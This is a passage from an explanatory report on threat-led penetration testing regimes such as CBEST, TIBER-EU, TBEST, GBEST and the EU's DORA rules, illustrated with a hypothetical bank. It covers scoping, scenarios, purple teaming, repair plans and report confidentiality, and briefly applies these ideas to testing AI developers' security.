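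But the test has not shown that an outsider could move money. An outsider's chance of success is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of then reaching the payment system. The leg-up made the first step certain, so the success in week ten is evidence only about the second. The test also doesn't show whether the blue team would have noticed a successful break-in, because none happened.

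If the report left out the leg-up, the board would think the testers had reached the payment system from outside the bank without help, and if it dismissed everything after week four as artificial, the board might ignore a serious weakness. The Commission therefore requires both the testers' report and the bank's final summary to list the leg-ups. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also asks the testers to record any other allowance the control team made.

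The realism of a leg-up also depends on the access it provides. An outsider could plausibly steal an ordinary account. If the control team had given the testers an administrator's account, the testers might have reached the payment system in a day, but Oostkade would have learned much less about the defences in between.

### Scenario X

Threat intelligence mostly describes what attackers have already done. After the pilots, DNB therefore added Scenario X, which gave testers more freedom to use methods that experts expected but nobody had yet seen. They could develop the scenario during the attack, using what they had learned about the bank. At Oostkade, for instance, they might notice that managers approve urgent payments by video call. They could then try to imitate a manager's face and voice, even if no known criminal group had yet robbed a bank this way.

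PwC objects that Scenario X, which was meant to be the last and most complex attack, comes too late. The earlier scenarios may imitate well-known techniques that modern security software is likely to detect, so the blue team may already be hunting for the testers when they try their most original idea. PwC suggests that starting with the stealthiest attack may be better.

This would give the new method a fairer trial, but the testers would know less about the bank when they designed it. At Oostkade, they might not yet have discovered how managers approve payments. They could avoid this by spending the first weeks quietly gathering information and running the noisier scenarios last. EU rules allow this, since testers may run scenarios one after another or at the same time.

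The same rules have made Scenario X less improvised. A test has at least three scenarios, of which at most one may be forward-looking and not based on a known threat. This scenario may be fictional. The control team's leader selects it before the attack, and the threat intelligence provider describes it in its report. After that, the testers can change the plan only with the approval of the control team's leader and the test managers.

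## The spread to other countries and sectors, 2018 to 2026

By 2018 Britain and the Netherlands had working schemes, and other countries were building their own. A bank with business in several countries could expect each national authority to ask for a separate test. The ECB warned in the first version of its TIBER-EU framework that incompatible schemes would make these banks spend extra money and effort, give inconsistent results and expose sensitive information unnecessarily. The exposure would grow with each test, because every test produces documents that explain how to break into the bank.

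### A European framework with national versions

The ECB (2018) published TIBER-EU on 2 May 2018, largely to make testing easier for firms that answer to several authorities. Each country's authorities choose whether to join. If they do, one of them, ideally the central bank, adopts the framework through its board and publishes a national guide, such as TIBER-DE in Germany.

Every national version must include the preparation, the research into attackers, the attack and a closing phase with a repair plan. In 2018 the common core also required outside companies to do both the research and the attack, but EU rules now let some institutions use their own testers. Authorities can add optional parts, such as the general threat report that DNB writes for the Dutch financial sector. They also decide whether banks have to take part.

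Differences in national law are one reason to have separate national versions. Testers may want to collect data on employees, search the dark web for stolen passwords or send someone into the building under a false identity. The ECB told authorities to check which of these methods their own laws allow.

The ECB illustrates how one country can recognise another's test with the example of a company that has its head office in Germany and is also important to the financial systems of the Netherlands and Belgium. The German authority leads because it has the main responsibility for supervising the company. It can run the test jointly with Dutch and Belgian officials, or alone, with the Dutch and Belgian authorities relying on the result. In the second case, the authorities agree at the outset which of them have an interest in the test. At the end, the company's board and the two hired providers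 sign an attestation that the test met the mandatory requirements, and the German authority confirms to the others that it oversaw the test. Under today's rules, the authority issues the attestation itself.

The Belgian authority may see only a summary of such a test, since the technical details stay with the company. If the company settles Belgian securities trades on a separate system in Brussels, a test that attacked only its payment system in Frankfurt could meet the framework's requirements without giving the Belgians any information about the Brussels system. The Belgians would therefore need to raise that system while the Germans and the company are still setting the scope. The ECB thought that a test run by all the authorities together might be inefficient for groups with subsidiaries in many countries. It left the authorities to negotiate afterwards how to share the results safely.

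Recognition also depends on the national schemes staying similar. The ECB set up a knowledge centre to train the national teams and monitor how they apply the framework. According to De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank, thirteen countries had introduced TIBER by 2022, and a bank could use one test in all of them. The ECB has since revised the framework to fit DORA.

### Schemes outside the EU

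In October 2018 the G7 countries published *Fundamental Elements for Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, a short, non-binding guide for firms and authorities. It has six elements: scoping and risk management, resources, threat intelligence, the penetration test, closure and repairs, and the use of anonymised data from many tests to find weaknesses that firms share. An authority that followed the guide would have a testing scheme similar to CBEST or TIBER.

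In Asia and Australia, different kinds of organisation introduced the tests. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority made iCAST (Intelligence-led Cyber Attack Simulation Testing) part of its 2016 framework for assessing banks' cyber resilience. The test is compulsory for riskier banks, which have to reach the framework's higher levels of maturity. In Singapore, the banks' trade association wrote the guidelines for AASE (Adversarial Attack Simulation Exercises) in 2018 with the central bank's support, and banks follow them voluntarily. Australia's CORIE (Cyber Operational Resilience Intelligence-led Exercises) began with a pilot in 2020 under the Council of Financial Regulators, where the central bank, the supervisors and the Treasury coordinate their work. The council has no legal powers, so only its members could compel a bank to take part.

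In the United States, New York's Department of Financial Services requires most of the firms it regulates to run a penetration test at least once a year, from inside and outside the network. An ordinary penetration test is enough, because the rule does not require researching likely attackers, keeping the test secret from the defenders or having an official monitor it. Under the federal bank regulators' joint handbook, examiners review the tests that banks arrange themselves.

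### TBEST: telecoms operators

The ECB mentioned telecoms and utility companies as possible further users of TIBER-EU. Telecoms operators in Britain have used their own scheme, TBEST, since 2018. Ofcom, the communications regulator, gave the fullest public description in its *General statement of policy under section 105Y of the Communications Act 2003*, issued in December 2022. Ofcom runs TBEST with technical advice from the NCSC and strategic input from the ministry responsible for telecoms security.

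The telecoms scheme keeps much of CBEST, including the hired attackers, the flags and the repair plan that the authorities monitor. An operator's core network carries all its customers' calls and data, so a mistake there could cut off millions of people. The operator, the NCSC and Ofcom therefore agree on flags that the testers can capture without entering the core. Ofcom's example is the platform that controls administrators' access to the core. If the testers get into this platform, they need not go further, because everyone assumes that they could have taken over the core as well. This protects customers' service but leaves any defences between the platform and the core untested.

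The scenarios changed more. Whereas CBEST tailors them to the bank's likely attackers, TBEST usually draws on four standard scenarios, which differ in where the attacker starts:

- on the internet
- inside the company, with an insider's privileges
- at an outside supplier
- at the operator's physical infrastructure, where this applies

A standard list makes it harder to overlook a route of attack and easier for Ofcom to compare operators. But two operators facing quite different attackers might get much the same test. The fourth scenario covers physical attacks, which CBEST leaves out. This suits an industry with equipment in exchanges, masts and street cabinets all over the country.

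Ofcom also describes a simpler way of gathering intelligence, in which the testing company, rather than a separate provider, uses open sources to research the critical systems and the employees and suppliers with access to them. But the NCSC is more closely involved than in today's CBEST. It helps choose the flags, hears the testers present their findings and has a say in approving the repair plan. An operator may therefore benefit from what the government knows about hostile states, even if the testers have used only public information.

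TBEST is voluntary, but since October 2022 Ofcom has had the power to order an operator to take a test. It can order one that risks damage or a security breach, provided the testers use only techniques that a real attacker might use. Ofcom prefers operators to volunteer because, in its experience, volunteers engage more with the test. It says it is less likely to order a test if an operator regularly takes part in TBEST. Operators must also test their own networks at appropriate intervals, whether or not they take part.

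An operator that volunteers still shows its weaknesses to a regulator that can fine it. In 2024 Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million over a failure of the emergency call service, though this had nothing to do with TBEST. DNB tried to remove this kind of worry by keeping supervisors out of the tests. Telecoms has a partial equivalent. The UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* says that the NCSC will not report operators to Ofcom for breaking the rules. Operators can therefore ask the NCSC for advice fairly freely, but in TBEST the testers present their findings to Ofcom as well.

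Very little has been published about the results. Ofcom told the government in its *Security report for the period October 2022-October 2024* (2024) that it was monitoring the security of seven large and twenty-nine medium-sized operators. It had not yet used its power to order assessments, so there were no compulsory tests under this power in the first two years. In its second report, Ofcom (2026) said it would use "targeted testing" over the following year to check whether operators complied. The published versions of both reports, which have some passages removed, do not mention TBEST.

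Ofcom confirms that the scheme is still running on its web page *Our network security and network resilience work* (2023), which was last updated in May 2026 and links to a TBEST handbook. In *Applications of TBEST for national critical communications*, two Ofcom officials, Newman and Baker (2025), presented the scheme at an engineering conference. But none of these accounts gives the number of tests, the operators tested or any findings, even in anonymous form.

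The best public evidence of how British operators cope with a state attacker comes from a real campaign by Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state. The group spied on targets in eighty countries, partly by exploiting known vulnerabilities and old equipment. When Ofcom discussed the campaign with the major British operators, it found that some needed to get better at searching their networks for hidden intruders. A threat-led test should reveal this weakness, but Ofcom does not say whether these operators had taken a TBEST test. The tests may have missed the weakness, the operators may have been slow to repair it, or they may not have been tested.

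### GBEST: government departments

The British government also adapted CBEST for its own departments and piloted the new scheme, GBEST, in several of them in 2017 and 2018. According to CREST, the accreditation body that also serves CBEST, the Cabinet Office then obtained funding for several tests a year. In the long term, it aimed to test every major department at least once every five years.

GBEST closely followed CBEST. Departments may hire only CREST-accredited companies, whose certified specialists carry out the live attack under a certified manager. Research and attack remain separate jobs, and CREST reports that the government advises departments to choose a different company for each. A GBEST test was expected to take slightly longer than the average CBEST test.

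The NCSC validates the threat intelligence and gives general technical assurance. A department with diplomatic or military secrets must expect attacks from foreign intelligence services. The NCSC can check a commercial company's assessment of these services against what the government knows, as GCHQ once did for CBEST.

The biggest change is who is in charge. Supervisors direct CBEST, but in GBEST each department leads and owns its test, and the Cabinet Office only coordinates the scheme. CREST does not describe anyone as having a supervisor's power over the department. A department that found a weakness in an old system might therefore postpone an expensive replacement more easily than a bank could.

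Government departments had to spend each year's GBEST funds before the financial year ended, so CREST expected many of them to look for testers around the same time. Because there were few certified specialists, tests could be delayed or rushed. A bank can more easily move its test by a few months.

The government later seems to have centralised the hiring of testers. CREST describes each department buying its own test, but in 2023 the Cabinet Office itself signed contracts for GBEST and a second kind of penetration test called GCASE. The Cabinet Office (2023) records a £556,000 contract with Pen Test Partners from October 2023 to March 2026. An apparently earlier version of the same notice, the Cabinet Office's *GSG Cyber Penetration Testing for (GBEST)* (2023), lists a value of £352,000 and an end date of March 2025, so the government probably extended the contract. Under a separate contract,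 Orpheus Cyber received about £100,000 for eighteen months of intelligence work (Cabinet Office, *GSG Cyber Threat Intelligence (GBEST)*, 2023).

If there were twenty major departments, the government would have to test four a year to meet its ambition of testing them all in five years. At that rate, the larger contract comes to about £226,000 a year, or £57,000 per test, and the intelligence contract would add about £17,000 per test. Even before any spending on GCASE, this looks like too little for projects that should last longer than a CBEST test. Either the government ran fewer than four tests a year or departments paid part of the cost from other budgets.

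The Government Security Red Team, which offers GBEST, also buys physical intrusion tests. Civil Service World's *Red team security unit to test departmental defences with hostile reconnaissance* reports a six-month deal worth £150,000 for exercises at three departments, in which the testers first watch each target in person. That is £50,000 per department, nearly as much as the estimate for a whole cyber-attack. Another government service, Cyber GSeC, runs purple-teaming exercises for departments and consults the red team about which departments should have one first.

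As with TBEST, little is known about the results. CREST mentions "several" pilots, which is the closest thing to a public count. Neither CREST nor the contract notices give the number of later tests, the departments involved or any findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Cabinet Office has come close to testing every major department within five years.

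## DORA makes the tests compulsory, 2022 to 2026

Under TIBER-EU, each country's authorities decided whether their banks had to take a threat-led test. The EU replaced these separate decisions with a common duty when it adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in December 2022. The act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, also covers other matters, such as how financial firms manage their technology suppliers. Articles 26 and 27 require the most important firms to take a threat-led test at least every three years. An authority can ask a firm to test more or less often, depending on the firm's risks and circumstances.

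### How the law and TIBER-EU fit together

The two articles leave most of the details to a second law. DORA required the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets to draft it with the ECB's agreement and "in accordance with the TIBER-EU framework". The European Commission adopted this law, Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, in February 2025, and it came into force on 8 July. It makes much of what the central banks had worked out with volunteers a legal requirement, including the control team, the leg-ups and the twelve-week attack.

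The ECB revised TIBER-EU to match the new rules. According to *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025), the revision added the legal deadlines and made purple teaming compulsory. Countries that adopt the framework can also now publish a short document that refers to the ECB's framework instead of writing a full national guide.

In November 2025 the ECB explained how it would test the banks it supervises directly. Its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) describes the law as the "what" of a test and TIBER-EU as the "how". For example, the law lists what the scope document must contain, and TIBER-EU gives guidance on writing it. Only the law is binding, and it takes precedence if the two conflict. In principle, an authority could run tests without TIBER-EU, but A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU and EU Digital Operational Resilience* reports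 that the ECB expected this to be challenging. The ECB was recommending its own framework, but the law does leave many practical questions open.

### Who must take a test

The Commission's regulation sets a threshold for each kind of firm:

| Kind of firm | When a test is compulsory |
|---|---|
| Banks | The bank is systemically important, globally or within the EU or a member state, or is part of such an institution |
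| Payment institutions | Payments above €150 billion in each of the past two calendar years |
| Electronic money institutions | Payments above €150 billion, or more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding, in each of the past two calendar years |
| Central securities depositories (which record who owns securities) | Always |
| Central counterparties (which stand between buyers and sellers) | Always |
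| Electronic trading venues | The largest national share of trading in a class such as shares or derivatives, or more than 5% of EU trading in one, in each of the past two calendar years |
| Insurers and reinsurers | Premiums above €1.5 billion and technical provisions (money set aside for claims) above €10 billion, plus at least one higher threshold |

The higher thresholds for insurers are €3 billion in premiums, €30 billion in provisions or 10% of all insurers' assets in the country. Insurers that sell life insurance must also hold more than 3.5% of those assets to qualify in the first place. An insurer with €2 billion in premiums, €12 billion in provisions and 5% of the assets would be below all three higher thresholds.

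An authority can exempt a firm above these thresholds if its importance, possible effects on financial stability or technological risks do not justify a test. It can also add a firm of a type not in the table, and the Commission mentions crypto-asset service providers as possible candidates. In both cases, the authority considers how large and interconnected the firm is, whether others could replace its services, how much it depends on technology and how well it can detect and handle attacks. The duty does not apply to microenterprises and some other small firms.

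It is less clear how a firm's security should affect the decision. A bank with poor defences has the most to fix, but it may learn little from an expensive test if the testers break in on the first day. A vulnerability scan would find many of the same faults for much less money. The ECB designed TIBER-EU for firms that are "sufficiently mature" in their technology, which suggests that the weakest firms should improve before they are tested. The Commission lists maturity among the criteria but does not say whether a low level counts for or against a test. An authority that exempted weak firms would need to make them improve by other means, or firms could avoid tests by keeping their security poor.

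### Who oversees the test

The ECB is the authority for the banks it classes as significant, mostly the largest in the countries that take part in its supervision. National authorities are responsible for most other firms. Malta's guide, the MFSA's *TIBER-MT and DORA TLPT-MT National Implementation Document* (2025), therefore leaves out significant banks.

The ECB updates its list of the significant banks that must take a test every year. It can assign each test to its own team or to a national one. De Nederlandsche Bank deliberately kept its testers' contacts away from its supervisors, but the ECB put its central testing team in the department that carries out on-site inspections. Each bank's supervisors advise on whether it needs a test and what the test should cover, then assess the results. The ECB describes the test as both a learning experience for the bank and "an effective supervisory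 tool".

The ECB does not count a voluntary TIBER test taken since January 2025 as a bank's compulsory test, or take it into account when scheduling that test. This prevents banks from meeting the requirement at a convenient time and with an easy scope, but it also gives them less reason to test themselves between compulsory tests.

A firm with business in several countries still needs only one test. Its own authority normally leads the test and informs the authorities of the other countries concerned. They then have twenty working days to ask to observe or to appoint their own test manager. In the ECB's earlier example of a German company that is also important in Belgium, a Belgian test manager could now argue for including the separate system in Brussels. The lead authority can limit the number of participating authorities if too many would make the test inefficient.

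### Choosing functions and scenarios

Under Article 26 of DORA, a test must run on live systems and cover several or all of the firm's critical functions, including outsourced ones. The firm writes the first draft of the scope, whereas in CBEST the regulator does. The firm's management body approves the draft before the authority decides whether that scope would produce an effective test.

The firm must list every critical function and explain why it has included or excluded each one, so that it is harder to hide a weak system. The European Commission gives seven criteria: the possible effect on the financial sector, the function's importance to the firm's daily business, how easily others could replace it, its links with other functions, its location, how far other firms depend on it, and any threat intelligence about it. A recital adds the function's symbolic or political status, because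 some attackers want attention more than money.

Oostkade's payment service for sixty smaller banks scores highly on most of these criteria. The bank's savings accounts matter to its daily business, but customers could open an account elsewhere and no other bank depends on them, so Oostkade could reasonably leave them out of the test. The criteria have no weights, however, so the authority might disagree if thieves had recently attacked savings accounts at similar banks.

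The threat intelligence provider then proposes scenarios that differ in their attackers and techniques and target every function in scope. The control team's leader selects at least three for the test and must consider the provider's recommendation, the test managers' comments, the firm's size and risks, and whether the testers think they could carry out each scenario. At most one of the selected scenarios can be forward-looking, like the Dutch Scenario X.

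Feasibility concerns could make scenarios with the most patient attackers less likely to be chosen. Testers can imitate a gang that steals a password and moves quickly, but not a spy who spends two years getting hired and promoted. They would have to start such a scenario near its end, with a leg-up.

The attack must last at least twelve weeks, and a large firm with many systems should allow more. The control team, the provider, the testers and the test managers must all agree that the attack is over. Time that the testers and the blue team spend working together openly to save the test counts towards the twelve weeks, so the covert part of the attack can be shorter.

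### Who may carry out the test

The testers need a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, at least two more people with two years each, and at least five earlier assignments between them. The intelligence staff need a manager with five years' experience in their field, one more person with two years, and three earlier assignments between them. They may not help to defend the bank at the same time, because they would then have an interest in making its defences look good.

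These requirements are lower than the British ones that Pen Test Partners describes, under which both lead testers need about eight years of full-time work. DORA also doesn't require accreditation by a single body like CREST. Under Article 27, testers can either have a certificate from an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. The EU needs enough testers for many countries and languages, so lower requirements make sense, but the authorities have to examine each team more closely. In exceptional circumstances, a firm can even hire testers who don't meet the experience requirements if it takes measures against the extra risk.

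Significant banks must always hire outside testers. Other firms can use their own employees if the authority approves and has checked that there are enough resources and no conflicts of interest. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's technology company for the past twelve months. The twelve-month requirement presumably stops a firm from giving outside testers a short contract and calling them employees.

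Every third test must use outside testers, and the European Commission counts a team of both internal and outside testers as internal. With a test every three years, a firm could go nine years between tests by a fully external team. Its own testers would know the systems better and might find more in twelve weeks. However, they would share some of their colleagues' assumptions about what is secure, and they would have to keep working with the people whose mistakes they had exposed.

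### The attestation

According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), the authority issues the attestation once the test manager has confirmed that the test followed the rules. The attestation gives the dates of the test, the number of days of active attack, the functions in scope and any of those functions that the testers did not attack. It also names the other firms, technology suppliers and authorities that took part, and lists the documents the authority examined.

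The attestation must also state whether the firm used its own testers and whether it relied on "Article 5(3), second subparagraph". The regulation has no such paragraph. The reference is probably left over from an earlier draft and meant to refer to the exception for inexperienced providers, which is now in Article 7(2).

The attestation does not have to include the flags that the testers reached or the weaknesses they found. An authority in another country that received only the attestation would learn that Oostkade's payment service had been under attack for 84 days, but not that the testers had created a payment instruction. To learn that, it would need the test summary, which authorities receive if they take part as observers.

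If a significant bank departs from the rules during a test, the test manager first warns the control team's leader so that she can correct the problem. If she does not, the ECB can end the test and order the bank to repeat it, in which case the bank loses more than a year's work.

### A calendar of sixty weeks

Suppose that Oostkade's authority notifies the bank on Monday, 5 January 2026 that it has to take a test. If the bank uses all the time it is allowed and the rest takes no longer than the typical or minimum time, the calendar looks like this:

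| Stage | Duration | Kind of figure | End of stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, up to the scope document | 6 months (26 weeks) | Ceiling | Week 26, 6 July 2026 |
| Threat intelligence | 4 weeks | Typical | Week 30, 3 August 2026 |
| Attack | 12 weeks | Floor | Week 42, 26 October 2026 |
| Test reports, replay and purple teaming | 10 weeks | Ceiling | Week 52, 4 January 2027 |
| Summary and repair plan | 8 weeks | Ceiling | Week 60, 1 March 2027 |

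The total of sixty weeks adds different kinds of figures, so it is neither a maximum nor a minimum. If Oostkade finished the scope in thirteen weeks, the replay in six and the repair plan in four, the same test would take thirty-nine weeks, close to the lower end of the nine to twelve months that the Bank of England gives for the average CBEST.

Most tests will probably take longer than sixty weeks. The calendar leaves out the time the authority needs to approve the scope document, the intelligence report and the attack plan, and to check the test reports. The European Commission sets no deadlines for these steps, and the eight weeks for the repair plan start only when the authority has told the bank that the test reports are complete. The calendar also leaves out the time the testers need to write their plan. If each of the authority's four checks took two weeks and writing the plan took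 three, Oostkade would finish in week 71, in the middle of May 2027.

Hiring can cause further delay. Oostkade can look for providers while it prepares the scope, but it must send the authority evidence of their experience before signing contracts and hire them before the testing phase begins. If the only suitable testers are busy until September, everything after the first stage is delayed.

### The first compulsory tests

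The authorities have published very little about the first compulsory tests. The ECB issued its guide on 21 November 2025. The next step, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow, was to tell the selected banks that they had to take a test. In March 2026 Anneli Tuominen, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote about the tests in a finance magazine. *Upgrading Banks’ Capacity to Manage Digital Risks* (2026), Debrecen Sun's news summary of her article, reports that she said systemically important banks must take a test every three years and that the results inform both banks and supervisors. The summary does not give the number of banks under test or any findings.

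The same article does give figures from other parts of DORA. For instance, 38% of the major technology incidents that firms reported for 2025 began with a change to their own systems, such as a faulty update. Authorities can evidently publish aggregate figures without exposing individual banks, and they could do the same for the tests once enough banks have completed them.

By autumn 2026, no authority appeared to have published a count of completed compulsory tests. The timing partly explains this. If the ECB had notified a bank in the week after it published its guide, the sixty weeks would not end until January 2027. National authorities could have started tests at other firms sooner, since the detailed rules came into force in July 2025, but even those tests might have lasted until September 2026.

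It is too early to tell whether compulsion makes the tests better or worse. A bank that wants only its attestation may propose as few functions and scenarios as it can and hope that the authority accepts them. Authorities can reject a scope that is too narrow, but their test managers need the time and expertise to recognise one.

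## After the attack: replay, purple teaming, repair and supervision

A simulated attack reveals a bank's weaknesses but does not fix them. At first, only the testers, the control team and the authority know about these weaknesses. In the closing stage, the testers pass on what they know to the bank's defenders, who would learn very little from hearing only that they missed an intruder. The bank also plans its repairs. Under EU rules, this stage can last eighteen weeks or more, while the attack may take only twelve.

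Purple teaming, in which the testers and the blue team work together openly, was once optional for banks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* explained how it might be done. An online copy of the earlier guidance, *Purple teaming in the closure phase*, calls it "optional but highly recommended", in addition to a compulsory replay of the attack. In 2025, the revised TIBER-EU and then the Commission's regulation made purple teaming compulsory. The replay covers only what the testers did during the attack, when the need for secrecy and safety stops them from trying many other things.

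### Two reports on the same attack

First, the leader of the control team tells the blue team that there has been a test. This can be awkward, because Oostkade's analysts may have spent weeks chasing an intruder while colleagues who knew about the test said nothing. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) warns that the blue team may find it hard to switch from defending to cooperating, and asks the control team to talk to the blue team regularly.

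The testers have four weeks to write their report. They list the flags they reached and missed, the techniques that worked and failed, and the weaknesses they found, with a recommended repair for each. The ECB also asks them how skilled an attacker would need to be to achieve the same results. Testers who imitate a foreign intelligence service may find that a moderately skilled hacker with ready-made tools could have done the same, in which case the bank has many more potential attackers than the scenario suggested.

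The testers also suggest causes for the weaknesses, but only provisionally, because they do not know why the bank set up its systems as it did. The blue team therefore writes its own report. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), it should take the testers' timeline and add what it saw and did at each step. It also searches its logs for the steps it missed. If a step left no trace, the bank would need better logging. If the step was logged but set off no alert, the bank would need a new alert rule, and if an analyst dismissed the alert, perhaps more training.

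The blue team can reject a finding if it gives its reasons and discusses them with the testers. It can also accept a finding but oppose the suggested repair, for example because it would break a system the testers don't know about. The blue team might use this right to protect its reputation, but the test manager can compare its report with the testers' report.

The blue team's report is due within ten weeks of the end of the attack. If the testers take their full four weeks, six weeks remain for the blue team's report, the replay and the purple teaming. The ECB strongly recommends holding both exercises once the report is well advanced, so the defenders may have only about a month to write most of it.

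### Replay and purple teaming

In the replay, the testers and the blue team go through each scenario step by step. In Oostkade's second test, the testers reached the payment system with an administrator's password from an old file. During the replay, they said exactly when they had used it. The analysts found the login in a server's log and realised that nobody had connected this server to the monitoring system.

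Purple teaming then deals with questions that the replay leaves open. The ECB describes three forms, which a bank can combine:

- In a tabletop discussion, nobody touches a computer, so managers without technical knowledge can take part. Oostkade's managers might work out how they would restore payments if attackers had disabled the whole system.
- The testers can repeat part of the attack on live systems. At Oostkade, they might log in with the stolen password again while the analysts watch, write an alert rule and check that it works.
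- They can also try something new on live systems, such as a route they discovered too late or the same technique from a supplier's connection.

Because the two sides are cooperating, they can examine steps that would have been too dangerous to take in secret. An engineer who knows the payment system can stand by and stop the testers as soon as something starts to go wrong.

The ECB prefers testers to clean up only after these exercises. This lets the blue team study the attack as the testers left it, but the testers' hidden ways into the network may remain for up to ten more weeks. Both reports should list any tools left behind so that the blue team can at least monitor them.

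### Working openly before the attack is over

Sometimes the testers and the bank's defenders have to work together before the attack ends. The Commission calls this "limited purple teaming" and treats it as a last resort.

The control team has to consider other options first. It can pause the attack until the defenders are less alert, or explain a detection with a cover story, such as an ordinary penetration test of one office. The ECB says testers often make the mistake of resuming after a pause with the technique the blue team has already detected.

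These options may not be enough if the blue team has called the police or is about to shut down a critical service. They may also not be enough if a real attack begins during the test, because the defenders need to know which intruder is part of the test. Limited purple teaming, which can take three forms, can cover a single scenario while the others continue in secret.

**Catch-and-release** is useful near the end of a test, when the blue team keeps detecting the testers and blocking their accounts. The blue team learns that a test is under way, though not necessarily what the scenarios are. When it finds signs of an intruder, it asks the testers over an agreed channel whether they are responsible. If they are, it lets them continue, for instance by reconnecting a laptop; otherwise, the bank may have a real intruder. The bank can then learn which later steps its defenders are able to detect,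 although they are more alert than usual because they know about the test.

**War gaming** may suit a test that the blue team discovers very early. Both sides know the flags, and the blue team tries to protect them and drive the testers out. This can show how well the defenders make decisions under pressure, but not whether they would have noticed the attack on an ordinary day.

When the testers cannot safely carry out a step alone, the two sides can use a **collaborative proof of concept** to gather evidence that it would work. For example, if Oostkade's testers think they could corrupt the payment database, they could explain how to the database's engineers, then try parts of the method on a test system or with dummy data. This gives detailed evidence about one weakness but little about whether an attacker could reach that point.

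### The repair plan

The bank then writes a repair plan, which under Article 13 of the Commission's regulation must give a root cause, a remedy, a completion date and a responsible person for each finding. The plan must also set an order of priority and state the risk of doing nothing and, where relevant, the risk of the repair.

Oostkade could deal with the administrator's password in two ways:

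| Part of the plan | Patch | Repair of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcoming | An old file contained an administrator's password | Administrators keep passwords in ordinary files, and nobody noticed when an intruder used one |
| Root cause | One employee was careless | Administrators have no quick, safe way to share passwords, and the monitoring system does not cover every server |
| Measure | Delete the file and change the password | Do this at once, then introduce a secure password store, search for other such files and connect the missing servers |
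| Person responsible | The administrator's manager | The head of infrastructure |
| Completion | Two days | Nine months |
| Risk of doing nothing | An intruder could use this password | An intruder with any employee's account might find another password and reach the payment system |
| Risk of the repair | Almost none | Administrators could lose access if the password store failed |

The patch is necessary, but it would stop only an attacker who used the same password. After its first test, Oostkade cut off the maintenance account whose login the testers had found in a spreadsheet, but made the mistake of not asking why staff kept passwords there. Three years later, the testers found another password in much the same way.

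The Bank of England sees a similar problem in its 2025 review of CBEST. It warns that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place, and that faults recur because of wider problems such as incomplete records of equipment, poor control of user accounts and weak oversight of suppliers. It recommends four practices:

- Firms should measure progress by the reduction in risk as well as by the technical work they have finished. Oostkade's milestone might be that nobody can get from an ordinary employee's account to the payment system, rather than that it has installed a password store.
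- They should check that a repair works in practice before treating the risk as solved.
- They should involve the board, senior managers and the people responsible for each risk, who can provide money and deal with delays.
- They should respond to the testers' broader recommendations as well as to individual faults, and coordinate the repairs with their other security projects.

The Bank of England presents these as examples of good practice, not as new rules. It does not say how many of the thirteen firms had weak plans, so the review does not show how common the problem is. In its CBEST guide, the Bank also asks firms to use a test's findings to check areas the test did not cover, since administrators who store passwords in files for one system probably do so for others.

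### Who sees the findings

A report that helps a bank repair its defences could also help a criminal break in. EU rules therefore give different readers different documents:

| Document | Written by | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' report | Testers | Control team, blue team, test manager |
| Blue team's report | Blue team | Control team, testers, test manager |
| Test summary | Bank | Senior management, the authority, authorities observing from other countries |
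| Repair plan | Bank | The authority, the bank's supervisor, authorities observing from other countries |

The test manager can ask for versions of the first two reports that leave out sensitive information, which includes anything an attacker could readily use. The ECB gives machine names and network addresses as examples. The testers and the blue team must each keep a register of every copy of their full report and who received it.

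The bank keeps the full reports, but must at least let the test manager read them at the bank. The authority can then check the details without storing them. If it kept complete reports on every large bank in the country, it would become a very attractive target for attackers.

The test summary has to explain the main findings and their causes but should not contain detailed technical information, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025). It should also mention defences that the testers could not get past, so that managers know what to keep.

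Leaving out detail makes the supervisor's job harder. A supervisor who reads only that Oostkade manages administrators' passwords poorly cannot tell whether this affects ten accounts or a thousand. They might also see that the testers reached the payment system but overlook the leg-up the testers were given. The European Commission therefore wants test managers to work closely with supervisors on the summary and the repair plan, so that supervisors interpret the findings correctly.

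During the test, however, it prefers to separate the two jobs, partly to keep the test secret. An official doing both could reveal the test by suddenly asking the head of security about the helpdesk.

### Making sure the repairs happen

The authority issues the attestation once it has approved the summary and the repair plan. It does not wait for the repairs, so Oostkade could receive its attestation while the testers' route to the payment system was still open. The testers' contract may also have ended by then, which leaves the supervisor to make sure the bank carries out its plan.

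In CBEST, the bank sends the regulator progress updates and officially confirms when it has completed each repair. A supervisor can ask for evidence, such as a new attempt at the route the testers used. If the bank misses a deadline, the supervisor can ask why, demand temporary protection and raise the matter with the board.

The Commission's regulation sets no specific penalty for late repairs, so authorities must rely on their general powers. Under Article 50 of DORA, these include imposing penalties and ordering a firm to stop breaking the rules. British regulators can require an independent expert's review at the firm's expense.

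The ECB reminds supervisors that a test is a snapshot and a chance for the bank to improve, and asks them to follow up the results with that in mind. Penalizing unjustified delays in repairs would fit this approach better than penalizing the findings, which would punish the bank for revealing its weaknesses.

Any new sector would also need an authority that could follow the repairs for a year or more and act if they stalled. An AI developer, for example, might agree to a test and write a good repair plan, then postpone one of the changes because it would slow the training of its next model. An authority whose role ended with the attestation could not intervene.

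An AI developer's test reports would need even stricter protection than a bank's. If the testers found a way to copy the model weights, their report would be a guide to an irreversible theft. The full report would be safer off the network that the testers had attacked. Giving the blue team the whole report, as banks do, would also be risky if one of the defenders might be working for a foreign government. Each defender could instead receive the part needed for a particular repair. The authority could read the full report on site and take away only a list of causes, repairs and deadlines.

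## What the published results show, 2014 to 2026

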